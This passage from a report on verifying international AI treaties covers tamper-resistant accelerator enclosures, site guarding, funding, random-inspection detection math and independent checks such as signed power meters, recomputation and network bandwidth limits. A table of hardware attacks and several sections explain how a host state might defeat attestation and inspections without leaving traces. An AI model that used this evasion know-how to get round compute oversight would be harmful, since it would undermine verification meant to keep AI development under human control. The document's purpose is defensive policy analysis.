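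For treaty verification, the safest compromise is probably for the accelerator to erase its signing key if it detects tampering, but keep working. The missing report would alert the verifier. If a false alarm or a hostile party triggered the erasure, the host state would lose its proof of compliance but not its computers.

### Guarding the building instead

The largest possible enclosure is the data center itself. Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon be able to fully protect accelerators against a highly capable state, and proposes a system that does not rely on their tamper resistance. Guards, cameras and inspectors would watch the site, and devices on its network cables would record cryptographic hashes of the traffic. The verifier could later choose some of the hashes and have the host state reproduce the work behind them in a secure facility.

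*Fingerprinting AI Cluster I/O Without Trusted Processors* (2026) estimates the storage needed to monitor an AI cluster's traffic. For 100,000 Hopper GPUs serving a model, the host would have to keep at most 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, under 1 percent of the cost of such a data center. Repairs and cooling could continue normally, because the GPUs would have no individual enclosures.

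This moves trust from the accelerators to the monitoring devices, which also need physical protection. The devices are simpler and far fewer, so each side could build its own and have several cross-check one another. But the host state would have to accept foreign equipment and regular on-site inspections, which remote attestation was supposed to reduce.

### Prototypes and funding

Spending on this work has been small. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) recommended $4.1 million in grants, including $1.2 million for the engineering company Amodo Design, a total of $1.3 million for two projects at Earendil, $271,000 for Oregon State University, and $461,000 for TamperSec, which develops enclosures for AI hardware. TamperSec's job advertisement, *TamperSec is hiring for 3 key roles*, claims that the company's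 product prevents even nanometre-scale changes to AI chips, but gives no test results.

Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, later issued a *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, now closed. According to *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, the call offered $2 million to $10 million for work that included prototypes and secure enclosures. Even at the upper figure, the two rounds total about $14 million, near the bottom of Petrie and Aarne's estimate for a complete programme.

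The US military is funding its own secure GPU. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Secure Edge/Internet of Things (SE IoT) Projects* (2025) lists $4.8 million for GUARD, with MMEC-Northrop Grumman as lead. According to MMEC's *GPU Unified Architecture for Resilient Defense (GUARD)* (2026), the prototype will combine mature commercial GPU technology with proven protection methods, because the military needs more security than the commercial market can support. GUARD is for equipment in the field, which an enemy may capture. That adversary resembles a host state, but unlike a data-center GPU, a field device does not have to share a rack with 71 others or run for years at full power.

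No public prototype yet combines a current data-center GPU, full cooling and a tamper-responding enclosure that outside attackers have tested.

### Which protection each attack calls for

An enclosure helps only against attacks that require somebody to get inside it. The last column assumes a tamper-responding enclosure that works as intended.

| Attack | Protection it calls for | Would the enclosure stop it? |
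|---|---|---|
| Leaks and faults triggered by the host's software (Foreshadow, Downfall, TDXRay, CacheWarp) | Updated processors and code that does not reveal its secrets through memory access | No |
| False measurements through misconfigured hardware (Fabricked, Mior) | Minimum firmware versions, or a guarantee processor that does not rely on the CPU | Fabricked no; Mior only if no one can add a device |
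| Reading the memory bus (WireTap, TEE.fail) | Memory encryption that never repeats, or CPU memory behind the wall | Yes, if the CPU's memory is inside |
| Altering memory traffic (BadRAM, Battering RAM, DDRop) | Freshness checks in the processor, or CPU memory behind the wall | Yes, if trusted staff install the memory before sealing |
| Relayed reports | A register of devices, and evidence that binds the CPU to the GPU | No |
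| Firmware rollback | Version counters in fuses, and keys that depend on the version | No |
| Forged microcode (EntrySign) | A corrected loader, with its version in the attestation report | No |
| Flaws in the GPU's read-only code | An independent guarantee processor, or replacement of the chips | No, if the attack works through an ordinary connection |
| Voltage faults (VoltPillager, the attack on AMD's security processor) | Glitch detectors, redundant checks, and regulators behind the wall | Mostly; the power cable still crosses the wall |
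| Memory faults caused by software (GPUHammer, GPUThor) | Error correction, and only approved programs on the GPU | No |
| Power and electromagnetic measurement | Masked cryptography, shielding and a filtered power supply | Partly |
| Laser faults and optical probing | Light sensors and an opaque wall that erases keys when breached | Yes |
| Ion-beam imaging of stored keys | Keys in erasable memory or generated by the enclosure | Yes, if no usable key remains in the fuses |
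| Keys copied by the manufacturer | Keys generated inside the device, and production that both sides can audit | No |

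## How many chips must be broken, and what inspection adds

A tamper-resistant enclosure doesn't have to stop every attack if the host state must tamper with hundreds of machines to hide anything important. The verifier therefore needs to know how many machines the state would have to alter, and whether an inspector could detect the changes.

### One break or four hundred

At the speed assumed earlier, each accelerator performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, or about 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days. A training run of 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold, would need about 3,200 accelerators for 90 days. That is 16 percent of the 20,000 at the declared site, or 400 servers with eight accelerators each.

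| Kind of break | Example | Work needed for 400 servers | What an inspector might find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-wide | Fabricked | Develop it once, then install a modified BIOS on each server | The modified BIOS, unless the state has restored the normal one |
| Repeated on each machine | DDRop | Fit 400 devices, at about $64,000 in parts, and leave them in place | The devices |
| Stolen key for one identity | TEE.fail | Extract 400 keys, then remove the equipment | Possibly nothing |

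If the verifier keeps a register of servers and requires each one to answer under its own identity, a state that steals one key can hide only the eight accelerators in the server it came from. Those eight would need 99 years to perform 10²⁵ operations.

Ansari doubts that any state could attack thousands of chips one at a time. That seems right for attacks that use an ion beam, but at WireTap's 45 minutes per key, a single workbench running day and night could extract 400 keys in 12.5 days.

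The register still makes cheating riskier, because the state has to take 400 servers out of service. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that devices log when they lose power, so that the owner has to explain the gaps. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that everyone who helps to defeat a technical check could disclose the cheating. That risk is lower for a model-wide break, which needs fewer people.

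Some violations need far fewer machines, and a register offers little protection against them. Ansari reports that fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model, typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation used in the original training. One percent of 10²⁵ operations would occupy four servers for 90 days, or one server for about a year.

### What random inspection can find

Suppose inspectors choose n accelerators at random and examine each one. Let f be the share that the host state has altered, and d the chance that examining an altered accelerator reveals the alteration. Each inspection then exposes the state with probability fd, and all n of them fail with probability (1 − fd)ⁿ. So:

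detection probability = 1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ

With 3,200 altered accelerators, f is 0.16. If inspectors never miss an alteration, d is 1 and each inspection fails with probability 0.84. The chance that 18 inspections all fail is 0.84¹⁸, or about 4 percent, so 18 are enough for 95 percent detection. If inspectors miss half the alterations they look at, they need 36 inspections.

These numbers are small because the violation requires so many chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) similarly notes that random sampling in arms control works quickly when a violation involves many items and compliant items do not vastly outnumber them.

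The host state could use fewer chips for longer. With only 200 accelerators, the run takes about four years and f falls to 0.01. One visit with 18 inspections then has about a 17 percent chance of exposing the state. But if inspectors come every 90 days, they make 16 visits and 288 inspections during the run, and the chance of detection rises to about 94 percent. It reaches about 50 percent within the first year.

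*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) reaches a similar result and puts a cheating state's gain from a slower run at less than 5 percent. A state that uses half as many chips needs them for twice as long, so each chip faces twice as many inspections. This result holds only if the alteration stays visible throughout the run.

#### Faster chips and smaller runs

Newer hardware makes inspection harder. The table gives the number of inspections needed for 95 percent detection at a site with 20,000 accelerators. The faster chip is three times as fast as the H100, the speed Shavit assumes for future hardware.

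| Training run | Accelerators altered | Share of site | Inspections if d = 1 | Inspections if d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, H100 | 3,200 | 16% | 18 | 36 |
| 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, faster chip | 1,070 | 5.4% | 55 | 111 |
| 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, H100 | 320 | 1.6% | 186 | 373 |
| 10²⁵ operations in four years, H100 | 200 | 1% | 299 | 598 |

A verifier that still made only 18 inspections after the site installed the faster chips would detect a 90-day run 63 percent of the time. With 200 of the faster chips, the slow run would take 16 months instead of four years. The third row applies if better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation. In the fine-tuning example, inspectors would have to open about 1,320 of the 2,500 servers to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the four altered servers.

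Shavit also estimates how many inspections would be needed worldwide. If ten million of the faster chips existed, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90 percent chance of finding a run of 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

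In Shavit's scheme, inspectors look for logs as well as damage. Each chip saves a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory at random times, on average once every ten days. A chip that trained for 30 days has a 95 percent chance of having saved at least one, and this chance plays much the same role as d. But the chip's firmware keeps the log, so a host state that has broken the firmware could stop the logging.

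#### What the calculation assumes

The state must not know in advance which accelerators the inspectors will choose, and it must produce every one they name. If it could claim that a missing accelerator had failed and been thrown away, it could hide the altered chips among genuine failures. At the 2 percent annual failure rate in the earlier example, the site has 400 genuine failures a year, twice the number of altered chips. Aarne and Petrie therefore want owners to dispose of failed devices verifiably, for example by sending them to a trusted facility for destruction.

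The inspectors also have to spread their choices over many servers. A state that alters a server will probably use all eight of its accelerators, so inspecting several from the same server adds little. If the 18 accelerators came from only three servers, the chance of detection would fall from 96 to 41 percent.

A value of 0.5 for d can mean two things. If inspectors miss half of the alterations by chance, inspecting more accelerators raises the probability of detection. If there is instead an even chance that their method cannot detect this kind of alteration at all, that probability never exceeds 50 percent, however many accelerators they inspect. The second case seems more realistic when the state has tested its attack on the inspectors' own equipment.

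### When an attack leaves no trace

If d is zero, the formula gives zero for every n. Inspectors could examine all 20,000 accelerators and find nothing.

Shavit accepted that a state with unlimited access can defeat a chip's attestation, but expected d to be high because most hardware attacks damage the chip in ways that would be nearly impossible to hide. WireTap, TEE.fail and Fabricked, all published since then, weaken this argument because they need not damage anything. Ion-beam work does leave damage, but a state is unlikely to choose it if a cheaper attack works.

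If a backdoor is added during manufacture, however, the state may not need physical access to the chips afterwards. Aarne and Petrie propose testing and imaging a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If 1,000 of a factory's chips were compromised, the sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one of them, and with 3,200 the chance would be 96 percent. Examiners would still have to recognise the backdoor. Imaging would find no discrepancy if the flaw were an unintentional design error, because every chip would contain it and match the approved drawings.

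The verifier can try to raise d before an attack happens. Seals over the memory slots and server covers would let an inspector see that a module had been removed, and cameras could record anyone who opens a server. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that people have defeated some Cold War seals, but think it would be difficult to do so on a large fraction of a data center's accelerators without detection. Seals don't protect against an attack delivered as a software update.

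### Tamper-proof chips, tamper-evident chips or a guarded site

Researchers disagree about how much physical protection a treaty needs. The flexHEG proposal, which would put a checking processor and an accelerator in a secure enclosure, sets the highest standard. Petrie and colleagues want the devices to be "robust to tampering even from state-level adversaries". They intend the devices to replace a neutral inspector, because rival powers may never agree on one. They also want to be able to enforce rules on a state that has openly abandoned the agreement. Such a state would have no reason to hide its tampering, so the device would have to disable the accelerator before anyone could bypass it.

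Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient where the aim is only to verify, as at the declared site. They also say that a system is secure enough if most actors would lose more than they gained by cheating. As a precedent, they credit the Biological Weapons Convention with deterring covert violations through impromptu inspections, but the convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme while a party to it.

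Ansari argues for tamper-evident assurance from the start, on the model of the IAEA. The agency keeps accounts of declared nuclear material and checks them through inspections and surveillance, rather than trying to make diversion physically impossible. Ansari's argument again depends on the limit to how many chips a state can attack one by one. In the formula, this standard requires a high d but allows for some chips to fail.

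This standard works only if attacks leave evidence, and model-wide software breaks may leave none. Inspectors who visit every 90 days might also find an altered server only after the training run has finished, when, Shavit notes, anyone can copy the trained weights undetectably. Shavit proposes setting the alarm threshold at a fraction of the forbidden amount and inspecting continuously, so that the verifier has a good chance of catching the run halfway through. As the table shows, a lower threshold requires more inspections.

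Others would rely less on the chip. Cankaya proposes guarding the building and monitoring its network, and Scher and Thiergart argue that more physical access can often substitute for technical methods that are not ready. In a guarded hall, the protection on each machine only has to slow an intruder down until a guard notices, which is much easier than keeping a state's laboratory out for years. Inspectors could also use perimeter portal monitoring, an arms control measure in which they continuously watch what passes through a facility's gates. At the declared site, they could examine every memory module entering, and the state would have to get 400 interposers past them.

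Guards and inspectors are intrusive, and the host state may suspect them of spying. Baker and colleagues answer that arms inspectors have worked for decades with host representatives beside them at all times. The host could also expel the inspectors, which would end the verification, but the verifier would know that it had ended. Guards cannot see a firmware attack that arrives over the network, and guarding a declared building gives the verifier no information about undeclared ones.

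Petrie and colleagues concede that less technical methods could make flexHEGs unnecessary if the states trusted each other enough to accept less secure and less private verification. Conversely, a state that refuses foreign inspectors probably has to accept much stronger hardware in its own machines. That hardware does not exist for the 20,000 accelerators already at the declared site, whereas Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now.

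### Checks that do not depend on the host's keys

Baker and colleagues doubt that the chips' own attestation will be reliable against a state. They expect the security features built into AI chips to have flaws that nobody can repair. They put the cost of replacing four million H100s at $120 billion. At the same $30,000 per chip, replacing the 20,000 at the declared site would cost $600 million. They therefore describe several checks that use separate hardware, with keys the host never holds. Most of this equipment still has to be built or tested against serious attackers.

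#### Sensors that belong to the inspectors

Inspectors could attach their own power meters to the servers and have each meter sign its readings. A busy accelerator draws a lot of power whether it trains or serves requests, so a reading alone would not reveal a training run. The verifier would have to compare the readings with the work the state declares.

Suppose the state declares that all 20,000 accelerators serve requests, while 3,200 of them secretly train. The work done by the other 16,800 has to account for the entire site's power and running time, so it looks about 16 percent slower than it should. A verifier who can predict the site's normal speed to within 5 percent would notice this gap, but one whose prediction could be wrong by 20 percent couldn't distinguish it from prediction error. The slow run on 200 accelerators leaves a gap of only 1 percent, which would be very hard to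 detect. Baker and colleagues accept this limit and consider such methods most suitable where a small amount of undeclared computing is not a major concern.

#### Recomputing a sample

The state could try to close the gap by inventing records of requests it never served. To prevent this, the verifier could make spot checks like those in Cankaya's scheme, recomputing a random sample of records whose hashes the state has already handed over. If 16 percent of the records are false and recomputation always exposes a false one, the same detection formula gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one in 18 samples.

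A verifier that checks records by recomputation has to accept close matches, because GPUs do not always produce identical results from identical inputs. A state might exploit that tolerance. According to Baker and colleagues, testing for records designed to deceive is an unsolved research problem.

The recomputation would run on a small trusted cluster. The verifier would supply and secure the machines, while the host state would control everything that leaves the cluster, so its model weights stay secret. If the cluster uses the same type of GPU as the declared site, a backdoor in that GPU could also falsify the check. To avoid this risk, the verifier could have the state convert its program to run on different hardware. Simulating the original chip in software would make the conversion unnecessary, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that this would take about 10,000 times as much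 computing.

#### Watching and limiting the network

Network taps would copy a random sample of the data that servers exchange, so the verifier could check whether the traffic fits the declared work. A tap between servers misses what happens inside each one, and tapping the links between individual GPUs would require new versions of proprietary hardware. The verifier also needs unencrypted traffic or the decryption key, so Blackwell's encryption of NVLink, which protects an honest customer, would hinder this check.

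Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the network as well as watching it. Inspectors would divide the site into groups of, say, 128 accelerators. Connections inside a group stay fast, but each group's connection to the outside carries only enough data for a chatbot's questions and answers, far too little for the updates that accelerators normally exchange during training. One group alone would need about six years to perform 10²⁵ operations. This check requires neither a signed report nor access to the state's code, though inspectors would have to make sure nobody adds a cable.

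New training methods could weaken a bandwidth limit. Ansari notes that developers have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, and cites research on methods that reduce the bandwidth needed for large-scale training a hundredfold. The verifier would have to account for such methods when setting the limit and lower it as they improve.

#### When attestation fails

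The inspectors' devices, one per server and 2,500 in all, would also need physical protection. A simple meter gives off little heat, so it could be sealed in an enclosure like those of bank security modules. To reassure the host that the devices are not spying, Baker and colleagues propose using simple, open designs with no internet connection and letting the host take apart a random sample.

These devices would be most valuable after somebody discovers a flaw in attestation. After a flaw like Fabricked, the verifier could use signed power readings and hashes of past work to test whether the declared work accounts for the computing the site did before the patch. If a vendor had to revoke the certificates of the site's accelerators, the site could also keep running under the same checks.
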